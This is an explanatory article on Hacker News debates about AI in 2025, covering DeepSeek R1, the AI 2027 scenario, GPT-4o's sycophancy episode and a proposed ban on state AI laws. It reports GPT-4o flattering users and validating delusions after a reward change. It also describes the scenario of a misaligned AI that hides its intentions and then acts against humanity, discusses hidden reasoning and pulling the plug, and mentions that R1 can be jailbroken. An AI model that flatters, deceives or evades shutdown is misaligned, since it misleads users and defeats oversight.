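# The Hacker News debate on AI progress and risk in 2025

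## Hacker News and the DeepSeek R1 threads of January 2025

Hacker News is a discussion site for programmers and startup founders, run by the investment firm Y Combinator since 2007. Users submit links or questions, and each submission has a thread of comments. Much of the discussion in 2025 was about artificial intelligence. The year's arguments started in January with a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, and moved on to a scenario of runaway AI progress, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, American state laws, AI that writes software, and whether investors had inflated a bubble. Many commenters were professional programmers who tried the systems the day they came out. Their threads record how technically trained people reasoned about AI before the outcomes were known.

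### How the site works

Anyone can read Hacker News or open an account under a pseudonym. Users upvote stories they find interesting, and each upvote adds to a story's points. The basic ranking formula divides the points by a power of the story's age, so a story needs new votes to stay on the front page, and most drop off within a day. User flags can also lower a story's rank, as can software that pushes down threads that get too heated. Moderators demote or restore stories, correct misleading titles and warn users who break the site's guidelines. The site ranks comments by a similar mix of votes and age, and established users can vote them down as well as up.

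Hacker News readers can see a story's score but not the scores of other people's comments. A thread therefore shows which arguments people made, who answered them and how well, but not what share of readers held a view, because a comment near the top may have had five upvotes or five hundred. A story's score doesn't measure agreement either, because people upvote what alarms them as readily as what they agree with. When meetpateltech submitted R1 on the day of its release, the story had 567 points within five hours, which is good evidence that readers were interested but not that they approved.

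Commenters are also a small, self-selected part of the readership, and some post far more than others. In a thread on the R1 research paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, a user called resters opened the discussion with high praise for the model and kept returning to defend it. Another user, deiznof, suspected that bots were marketing DeepSeek, while evertedsphere blamed ordinary influencers chasing the topic of the week. Nobody in the thread could settle which it was. Daniel Gackle, the moderator who posts as dang, wrote in June 2026 that the site is "simply divided" on AI. He sees far more of the site than its readers do, but he did not say in that remark how large either camp is.

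### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to predict what comes next, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is also a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 showed users all of these steps, whereas OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released the previous September, showed only a summary. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that training produces, under a licence that allows commercial use. Anyone with the hardware could run this open-weights model, alter it or sell access to it.

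Hardware was a real obstacle because the full R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek therefore also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training existing open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on text generated by R1. This technique, called distillation, was soon central to an accusation against DeepSeek.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model. The company mainly used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. It started with a base model, DeepSeek-V3, and gave it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and a simple program scored each one by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the code against tests. The score also depended,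 to a lesser extent, on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers, but no human judged the reasoning itself.

The next step turns the scores into a training signal. Each answer receives an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers, all in the right form, and only the first is correct. Counting correctness alone, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.58. Training then makes the words in the first answer more probable and the words in the other three less probable. If two of the four answers were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a correct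 answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

To keep training stable, the method caps how much credit the model can gain from changing the probability of any one answer in a single update, and it applies a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. PPO, an older method, trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group makes that network unnecessary, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

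DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 answers to each of 32 problems per step, or more than five million answers in total. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to stop, write "wait" and rework earlier steps without having been shown how. It also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For R1, the team added a few thousand readable examples at the start, a reward for staying in one language, some 800,000 further training examples and a last round of reinforcement learning that covered helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition.

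### The cost of training and the fall in Nvidia's shares

The most widely repeated number came from an earlier paper about R1's base model, V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to meet American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The report notes that this total excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Because the total is a hypothetical rent for one successful run, it also excludes salaries and the purchase of the 2,048 chips, and it predates the reinforcement learning that produced R1. It was therefore not comparable to the whole budget of an American laboratory, though some people compared the two.

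DeepSeek's figure holds up for what it covers, though. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training cost, along with V3's published size and data, to estimate about 2.5 million chip hours, close to DeepSeek's number. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours to train on the faster H100 and performed about as well or worse. Most of this elevenfold difference comes from V3's "mixture of experts" design, which sends each piece of text through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Llama uses all 405 billion, about eleven times as many, and the two models learned from similar amounts of text.

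On Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% to $118.50. The company lost $589 billion in market value (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*), the largest one-day loss by any company in US history (Nusca, 2025). Most observers blamed DeepSeek. Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock* disagreed, because R1 had been public for a week and V3's cost figure for a month. It suggested that traders may instead have heard of President Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which he announced later that day without causing a second fall, but it acknowledged that it could not prove this. The delay counts against the usual explanation, but markets can be slow to take in a technical paper, and nobody has shown that the tariff plan leaked.

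### Was R1 as good as claimed?

The user resters considered R1 better than Claude 3.5, Gemini and OpenAI's most expensive version of o1. just-ok replied that it was not better than o1, and AndyNemmity, who tried it after reading the praise, found it nowhere close to Claude. A few people described their tests in detail. In the *DeepSeek-R1* paper thread, hmottestad gave R1 three programming questions that o1 pro had recently attempted. R1 failed a website-building task that o1 had solved at once, even though R1's visible reasoning contained the right idea. Neither model solved a question about comparing text in Java, though R1 had the better idea. Both fixed a problem with a build tool. In the release-day thread, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), tkgally reported testing R1 on Japanese grammar, word puzzles and editing English prose, and found it much better than DeepSeek's preview model but still behind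 o1. tkgally cautioned, as few others did, that the sample was small and the grading subjective.

People disagreed partly because they were testing different models. littlestymaar pointed out that software sites and video makers were presenting the small distilled models as R1, so someone who ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama on a laptop had not tried the model that resters was praising. When pizza noted that this small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most of DeepSeek's published benchmarks, noodletheworld strongly doubted that it was more than slightly better than others of its size. qeternity thought people could learn more from the result about benchmarks than about the model.

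R1's training explains much of the remaining disagreement. A commenter called heywoods suggested that reasoning models would do better on questions with definite answers than on fuzzy ones, because training rewards definite answers. The paper's results support this. R1 reached the 96th percentile of human competitors in programming contests, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it had not improved greatly on V3 in software engineering, where tests run too slowly for large-scale reinforcement learning. A user with a contest-style puzzle and a user with a broken build script could therefore honestly reach opposite verdicts. Price also mattered. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, put R1's price to developers at a twenty-seventh of o1's for similar quality. At that price, many buyers would accept a slightly weaker model.

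The longer-lasting question was how far behind open models would stay. just-ok argued that being even a little behind is "a gap that grows exponentially every day". acchow replied that open models had stayed six to ten months behind. In the *DeepSeek-R1* release thread, wrasee put the delay at six to twelve months and attributed it to the leaders' original research. In December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best public American ones by some months, so acchow and wrasee were right about the length of the delay. just-ok's worry still applies in a weaker form, because models now improve more in a few months than they did in early 2025, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. matthewdgreen asked at the time how companies would earn back enormous budgets that had bought a head start of six to twelve months.

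### Would cheap training mean fewer chips?

After Nvidia's shares fell, this dispute got its own thread, *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*. One commenter recalled that network engineers around 1990 had planned for video on demand assuming it would need about 50 times the bandwidth of an ordinary Netflix stream today. Faster networks helped, but compression made internet video possible. The commenter argued that chips improve slowly, while a better algorithm can upset an industry almost overnight.

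Another user used the same example to argue the opposite, saying that cheap video led people to watch far more of it and the network companies earned more. Several people called this effect the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The effect is possible but not guaranteed, as one commenter pointed out. If each task needs a tenth of the computing, demand for chips rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks.

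In the best case against Nvidia, one commenter assumed that the AI market would grow tenfold and that each unit of work would need half as much chip time, so Nvidia would sell five times as much. By the commenter's reckoning, Nvidia's share price reflected expected growth of 40% a year for a decade, or about 28-fold. The same comment claimed that AI work would move from Nvidia's chips to ordinary processors, which others quickly corrected, but the arithmetic does not depend on that claim. Another reply cited Cisco, whose shares were still below their 2000 peak even though the internet it sold equipment for had grown enormously. Much of the thread treated chip demand and the return on Nvidia's shares as the same question, though they are separate.

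Users also separated the cost of training a model from the cost of running it. One estimated that DeepSeek had made training 10 to 30 times cheaper but running only about twice as cheap. Reasoning models cost more to run because they write hundreds or thousands of words before answering. Nvidia made a similar argument in its own defence, saying that running such models takes "significant numbers of NVIDIA GPUs", as Slashdot reported in *Nvidia Dismisses China AI Threat, Says DeepSeek Still Needs Its Chips*. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said much the same in an interview that Fortune (2025) covered in February. Nvidia had a commercial interest in making this argument, and later events have confirmed it.

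The fear that cheaper AI would leave chip makers without orders faded within a year. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* (2026) cites the rise in Nvidia's share price as evidence. The 28-fold calculation covers ten years and remains unresolved. It is also still unclear whether the spending on data centers will be profitable, a question that dominated Hacker News later in 2025.

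### Had DeepSeek copied OpenAI?

At the end of January, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its models and suspected DeepSeek, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model*. Fortune (2025) noted that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details. 404 Media pointed out the irony of the complaint, given how OpenAI had collected its own training data.

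Hacker News users had already been arguing about whether DeepSeek trained on other models' outputs. When astrange asked DeepSeek's chatbot for its autobiography, it answered that it was Claude, which seemed suspicious. bashtoni replied that Claude would answer the same question by saying it was ChatGPT, because all these models are trained on one another's output. A model's account of its own origins is weak evidence, since training on a web full of chatbot transcripts could produce the same reply. Mond_ made the stronger objection that OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so there was little of it to copy. karmasimida agreed that o1 had opened the way, but thought R1-Zero proved that DeepSeek did not need o1's outputs.

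R1-Zero is the best evidence in DeepSeek's favor. It learned to reason from scores alone, and swyx, a commenter who collected links on the subject, was already listing independent reproductions of the method. But R1-Zero started from V3, which was trained on web pages. In a later, expanded version of their paper, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it added no such text on purpose in the final phase of that training. Some OpenAI text therefore reached the model, but neither OpenAI's unpublished evidence nor DeepSeek's own account can settle whether DeepSeek also collected answers deliberately.

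### Censorship and Chinese origin

axegon_ listed subjects that R1 would not discuss, among them the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Tibet and the camps in Xinjiang. In a separate exchange, bboygravity complained that the model turned into a liar on anything to do with the Chinese Communist Party. resters replied that every model has political filters and that foreign models might in time give Americans the soundest reasoning about their own government. audunw called this a false equivalence: a Western model will argue both sides of a shameful episode in American history, while a Chinese one behaves as if certain events had never happened. gonzan noted that Western models refuse other things, such as erotic stories. That is true, but a refusal to write erotica withholds no facts, so audunw had the better of this exchange.

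Commenters raised two problems, privacy and censorship, and open weights solved only the first. yehosef warned that the free model was bait to get users to type their secrets into DeepSeek's website, and chaosprint objected to a notice that the provider might train new models on users' prompts. Simon Willison, who posts as simonw, replied to chaosprint that anyone running the weights on their own machine could watch the network traffic and confirm that no data left it. lhl named three other hosts that did not keep users' data. Every copy of the model kept the censorship, however, because DeepSeek had trained the refusals into the weights. reocha wrote that the model "works fine locally", then withdrew the claim after finding that the 14-billion-parameter version also refused.

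### What had export controls achieved?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. On the day of R1's release, sschueller replied to a comment marvelling that so small a company could compete with OpenAI, and predicted that the newest restriction would backfire. In this view, scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes more narrowly that even effective controls cannot stop a country from building models near the frontier. It also quotes DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that money had never been the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His remark is evidence that the controls did constrain DeepSeek, even though it had trained V3 on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with them.

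Despite the controls, Chinese companies' published models have since stayed within months of the frontier. It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed those companies, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted access to chips. A Chinese shortage of computing power also shapes the AI 2027 scenario, which appeared on Hacker News that April.

### How little the threads said about safety

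The threads contain surprisingly little about danger, given that DeepSeek had released a powerful reasoning model it could not recall. In the *DeepSeek-R1* release thread, jstummbillig called the lack of any lasting advantage in software "fantastic for the world", and HeatrayEnjoyer objected that the downsides started at a dystopia worse than Orwell's. rtsil replied that dystopia was more likely if a single company controlled all the models, and CuriouslyC expected it from an autocratic government allied with technology magnates. The exchange ended in a joke about a third world war. Both replies are serious arguments about power, but neither addresses what a hostile user could do with a model that no one can withdraw.

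Outside Hacker News, Zvi Mowshowitz gave one of the four parts of his review, *On DeepSeek's r1*, to policy and existential risk. In the expanded version of its paper, DeepSeek warns that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further training can remove the model's protections. It rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January, evertedsphere had listed the near absence of talk about "safety" and "alignment" among the things that set DeepSeek's release apart from those of its American rivals.

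Commenters came closest to a technical safety question when they discussed the visible reasoning, which they mostly enjoyed. pixl97 suggested that hiding a model's reasoning might be necessary to keep harmful text from users, then imagined o1 plotting murder and a coup for a minute, out of sight, before replying "Hello". Another user asked for more of these. The paper's results raise the same concern more seriously. R1-Zero, trained on correct answers alone, began mixing languages in ways that people struggled to follow, and the reward that kept R1's reasoning readable slightly lowered its scores. No one in these threads remarked that a developer who cared only about results would have had a reason to leave that reward out.

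## April: the AI 2027 scenario and the flattering GPT-4o

On 3 April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, an imagined timeline in which AI overtakes human ability within about three years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on policy at OpenAI and broke with the company in 2024. In 2021 he had written a five-year forecast of AI that proved unusually accurate. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped with the writing and publicity. Three weeks later OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people used through ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter its users.

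### The scenario

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* explains how the scenario unfolds. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. This produces better AI, which speeds up research further, so AI passes human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model and nearly keeps pace, so both countries cut corners on safety.

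The story then splits into two endings. In one, the developers keep racing with a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The AI waits until the automated economy can run without people and then moves against them, perhaps as early as 2030. In the other, the developers slow down and fix the problem, and power passes to a few dozen technology magnates and American officials. mchusma enjoyed that even this "slowdown" has a robot economy, a cure for aging and work on a Dyson sphere (a structure for capturing a star's energy) by 2030.

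Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the explosion, but his median was 2028. The two can differ when a forecast has a long tail. If someone gives 2027 a 25% chance and spreads most of the rest thinly over later years, 2027 is the most likely year, but the explosion will still probably come later. Alexander and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In a May thread, Aurornis complained that the website had called the scenario "roughly our median guess", and that Alexander had said they kept the date partly because changing it would be annoying. The complaint was fair, because many readers saw only the website.

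### Arguments that progress would slow

Tenoke submitted *AI 2027* (2025) to Hacker News on the day it appeared, and the thread reached 949 points and 621 comments. ahofmann, who writes PHP software for a living, called the article "horse manure". He predicted that there would be no AGI (artificial general intelligence, here an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people) and ended his comment with "See you in two years".

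PollardsRho doubted the scenario on more careful grounds, arguing that model quality rises with the logarithm of the resources spent, so each equal gain takes a fixed multiple of the resources the last one took. If one step takes ten times as much computing, three steps take a thousand times as much. PollardsRho compared AI with cars, which have become much more efficient without anyone expecting one that needs no fuel. lumenwrites, arguing with other programmers in the thread, asked why progress would stop just there, and said it would slow sharply only if better algorithms, better chips and new investment all stopped at once.

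A model that the scenario's authors published in 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shows where the two arguments meet. It treats general capability as a score with two parts:

capability = a × log(training compute) + b × time + a constant

Each tenfold increase in computing adds a fixed number of points, as PollardsRho said. But better methods also add points every year with the same amount of computing, as lumenwrites argued. Progress can therefore continue even if PollardsRho's premise is true, as long as companies can keep multiplying their spending or researchers keep finding better methods, and so far both have happened.

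siliconc0w raised two narrower objections, that nobody could build enough electricity supply by 2027, and, as heywoods had suggested in January, that reinforcement learning works well only where answers can be checked. Grading answers in law, for instance, needs slow and expensive human experts. tsurba, a machine-learning researcher, agreed, noting that the method DeepSeek had used for R1 needs a ladder of scored problems of rising difficulty, which most interesting open-ended questions lack.

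This objection has held up better than most. AI's most impressive gains since then have come in mathematics, where siliconc0w expected reinforcement learning to keep working. Those gains are little evidence of how far the same training will go in law or management.

Aurornis thought AI 2027 had drawn an exponential curve and then invented events to fit it, ignoring physical limits such as chip manufacturing. joshjob42 replied by citing the scenario's separate compute forecast, which assumed that the leading company would run its AI on about 10,000 very large chips by late 2027, together equal to roughly a million of Nvidia's H100s. joshjob42 found this in line with existing growth, and estimated that each chip could run about 1,000 copies of a human-level model at human speed, or some ten million copies in total. joshjob42 conceded that a model able to do Nobel-level research might need 10,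 100 or even 1,000 times as much computing; at 1,000 times, the same chips could run only ten thousand copies.

The reply defends the hardware but not the order in which the story and the models were developed, and Aurornis was partly right about that order. In a June thread about a critique of the forecast, shaldengeki quoted people involved in the project saying they had written the story iteratively and used the numerical models largely to check it. That is a reasonable way to build a scenario, but readers who thought the story was based on the charts had misunderstood them. AI 2027's authors have since acknowledged an error in a graph of coding ability they had shared.

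zurfer doubted that one laboratory would keep increasing its lead, because the previous two years had brought ever closer competition and constantly changing leaders. If the leader used most of its chips for research, a rival would serve the customers and have more money to spend on research later.

### Doubts about danger

Most of these objections concern timing. Someone can accept all of them and still think advanced AI would be dangerous whenever it arrived. In June mitthrowaway2, a self-described "AI doomer", thought the forecast was unsound and feared that in 2028 it would discredit people worried about AI. hollerith felt the same and asked readers not to dismiss the danger along with the dates.

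mattlondon doubted the danger itself, or at least its usual form. A rogue AI would need a huge data center, so people could "literally pull the plug". coffeemug answered that a clever one would hide its intentions until farms, power grids and sanitation depended on it. rytill objected to the word "just" in the claim that people would just have to do it, since switching off something so profitable is a very hard collective decision. mattlondon had half conceded this already by naming creeping dependence as the more realistic risk. By the end of the exchange the disagreement was about whether people would act in time, and nobody had disputed that a data center has an off switch.

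Commenters in Tenoke's thread debated whether anyone could choose to slow down after amelius wrote "If we don't do it, someone else will". achierius replied that Google and others had held back their research until OpenAI forced them to move faster. pixl97 thought somebody would always go ahead unless regulation prevented it. HeatrayEnjoyer pointed to existing limits on cloning, biological weapons and nuclear stockpiles, and thought AI would be easier to control because nobody can dig advanced chips out of the ground.

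throw310822 considered a few years' difference in the date irrelevant. It makes little difference to whether the danger is real, but a great deal to what governments could do about it first.

### The predictions in December 2026

Several commenters made testable predictions. kubb listed things AI would be unable to do by 2027. In May, jmccambridge noticed that the scenario contained no GDP forecasts and offered a bet that US economic growth would not exceed 10% in any year to 2030. That is a few points above the highest annual growth of the past 60 years.

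| Commenter | Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ahofmann | No AGI; LLMs remain tools that get "slightly, or quite a bit better" | April 2027 | Not yet due. No AGI, but much more improvement than the wording suggests |
| kubb | AI cannot build a software system that solves a real problem | 2027 | Wrong |
| kubb | AI cannot make 3D models or a sprite sheet (a set of matching images for a game) | 2027 | Wrong as worded |
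| kubb | AI cannot write a compelling novel, design a building, teach or operate heavy machinery | 2027 | Not yet due, and mostly without an agreed test |
| tsurba | Scaling up LLMs will not produce one system for all physical or intellectual work | April 2027 | Not yet due. Progress in mathematics has been far faster than tsurba expected |
| siliconc0w | Electricity will hold AI back by 2027 | 2027 | Not yet due. Computing grew mostly as the scenario assumed in 2025 |
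| zurfer | No laboratory steadily increases its lead | No date | Right so far |
| jmccambridge | US growth stays at or below 10% in every year | 2030 | Not yet due. No sign of such growth |

kubb's list shows how much depends on wording. lumenwrites and cheevly pointed to tools that were already making 3D models and consistent game art, and kubb replied that the real test was whether AI could replace an artist or a teacher. pixl97 described bulldozers that cut down a hill with one person supervising several of them, whereupon kubb specified an excavator building a stretch of road. The revised tests are harder and probably closer to what kubb had meant, but they are different predictions.

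AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. On a test of fixing real software problems, for example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. The group had also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but found a lead of at most two months, as zurfer would have expected. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of 70–90%. It lists two clear misses for mid-2026: China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and American companies' security was worse than the scenario assumed.

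A pace of 75% is impressive for a forecast that many commenters called science fiction. But the authors chose the measures, and the 2025 result ranged from 58% to 84% depending on how they combined them. More important, these grades cover only the gradual part of the scenario, before the intelligence explosion it predicts for 2027. A forecaster could be right that agents would steadily improve and still be wrong about the explosion.

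Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, though the 70–90% figure he uses is the *AI 2027* team's own. He also finds no large effect on employment or national output yet,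 which favors jmccambridge's bet.

### Is AI speeding up its own research?

The scenario depends on this loop, and Google DeepMind gave two different accounts of it in autumn 2026. According to Decrypt's summary of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times at the end of November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. He didn't claim that the loop ran without people.

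The statements may be compatible, and neither shows that an intelligence explosion is under way. AI can take over a lot of work, and even bring products out sooner, without changing the long-run trend, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments. The October statement comes from a formal safety report and the November one from an executive talking about his own products, so the report deserves more weight for now.

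The simplest forecast is of when a leading company would sooner lay off its human programmers than give up AI for coding, and the date depends heavily on how much AI already speeds those programmers up. Kokotajlo estimated in mid-2026 that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that the milestone lay at about twenty times normal speed. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. If the true speed-up was only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the gain starts at 0.04 and needs almost nine doublings, which puts the milestone in 2030. Kokotajlo's own median for the milestone reached late 2029 before AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it back to mid-2028.

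### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

*AI 2027* described a fictional model of late 2025 that was often sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with people at the expense of the truth. A real example came much sooner, with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples, including one that Simon Willison shared on Hacker News, in which ChatGPT said that a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and recommended investing $30,000. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

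OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the probable cause. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each answer on several criteria, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

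An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.66. If each counts for half, the flattering one scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody wants that.

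OpenAI's tests missed the problem for related reasons. Its safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users, and none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely on ratings, preferences and usage, so agreeable answers were likely to score well, as they had in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the test results looked good. It has since promised to let such concerns block a release.

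### The argument over psychosis

The thread on OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter first report, had 557 points. thethethethe wrote that an acquaintance was going through a rapidly worsening psychotic break while talking to ChatGPT for long periods, and that the update had not helped. siffin replied that someone that ill will find validation anywhere, even in a street lamp's halo. thethethethe answered that psychosis gets worse in stages and that people recover with treatment. They added that a chatbot that always agrees and is available on someone's phone at any hour could make the psychosis worse before the person gets help.

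voidspark disputed a widely shared screenshot in which ChatGPT seemed to encourage a user who had stopped taking medication. In a fuller conversation that voidspark linked, the model eventually told the user to stop and call the emergency services. thethethethe had read it and pointed out that it began by treating the voice of God as potentially "real and sacred". The model changed course only after the user asked why it had not recommended a doctor, a question that a person in psychosis would hardly ask. voidspark maintained that hundreds of millions of users will always produce some edge cases. That is true, but a rare harm among so many people can still be a large one, and on the conversation itself thethethethe had the better argument.

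Later evidence supports the concern about scale but doesn't establish that chatbots are the cause. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 350,000 people even among the 500 million weekly users it had reported that spring. Psychiatrists have also described patients whose delusions grew during long exchanges with chatbots. But people in psychosis also use popular products, and neither the estimate nor the case reports show how many would have stayed well without a chatbot.

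### Would paying customers get a more honest product?

derektank hoped that chatbots would avoid the fate of Facebook, whose users were never its customers. A company that lives on subscriptions has to please the people who pay. krackers expected it to seek a long-term bond with users and make leaving difficult, while keeping the manipulation too mild to notice. SeanAnderson's experience gives derektank some support: the update felt good at first, but within a while the praise seemed placating and trust in the model dropped sharply. Obvious flattery is bad for business. krackers was worried about the less obvious kind, and nialv7 added that GPT-4o was available free, with a usage cap, to draw people in, so many of its users were not paying customers at all.

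In its first report, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. esafak welcomed this as a change the whole software industry needed. im3w1l thought it sounded like reinforcement learning on user retention, which might have undesired effects of its own. Measuring long-term satisfaction would identify users who enjoy a compliment but regret the advice days later, but it would miss someone who becomes dependent on the chatbot, keeps using it for months and reports being very satisfied. OpenAI did not explain in either report how it would distinguish that person from one who returns because the answers are good.

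## May to July: state AI laws and coding agents

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o though no law required it to. Two weeks later, House Republicans added a clause to a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. Hacker News users argued about the clause in May. In June and July they turned to AI that writes software, which many of them could test at work, and to a trial that timed programmers with and without it.

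### The proposed ban on state AI laws

The clause would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. Hacker News users discussed the moratorium in two threads in May, *GOP sneaks decade-long AI regulation ban into spending bill* (117 points) and *Behind Silicon Valley and the GOP's campaign to ban state AI laws* (115 points).

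AuryGlenz thought California was about to stifle the American AI industry, and that even a tiny chance of AGI made this a matter of national security. briandear worried about conflicting rules. He asked whether Virginia law would bind a user in another state if an app ran in a Virginia data center, and whether a Californian company's employee in Nevada could still use AI if California banned it. firesteelrain supposed that Congress meant to stop the patchwork of state laws first and write national standards later. paulryanrogers replied that a Congress wanting uniform rules would pass them, since federal rules generally override state ones. The bill contained no such rules, which firesteelrain accepted as a valid criticism.

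int_19h called the states "laboratories of democracy": if one state's rules were too heavy, others could lure its companies away. AuryGlenz had made nearly the same point, suggesting that Republicans would be smarter to let California drive its technology firms elsewhere.

henning asked whether the ban would cover the temperature controller in an espresso machine, and magicalist, quoting the bill's definition, answered "almost certainly yes". The definition covered any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace human decisions. A simple temperature controller probably falls outside it, but a credit score clearly falls inside. hiatus noted that the ban would hit New York City's 2021 law requiring bias audits of hiring software. tantalor thought states could escape by writing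 broader laws that covered all hiring software, automated or not. Smeevy doubted that this would work against a ban worded so widely.

Commenters also disputed whether Congress had the power to do this. cmeacham98 suspected a violation of the Tenth Amendment, which leaves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. pfdietz and twoodfin pointed to the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states and override state laws on it. Gormo replied that Congress still can't issue commands to state legislatures, and that a state with authority over insurers could surely decide how they use AI. Courts have read the Commerce Clause so broadly that Congress could probably have set national rules for AI companies. But Gormo's objection was reasonable because this bill set no such rules and only told states what not to enforce.

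Catastrophic risk hardly came up. Commenters worried about biased hiring, self-driving trucks and insurers using AI to deny claims. conartist6 raised a question of liability, asking whether someone could release a murder drone and escape punishment because an AI had done the killing. Commenters mentioned AGI mainly as a reason to regulate less.

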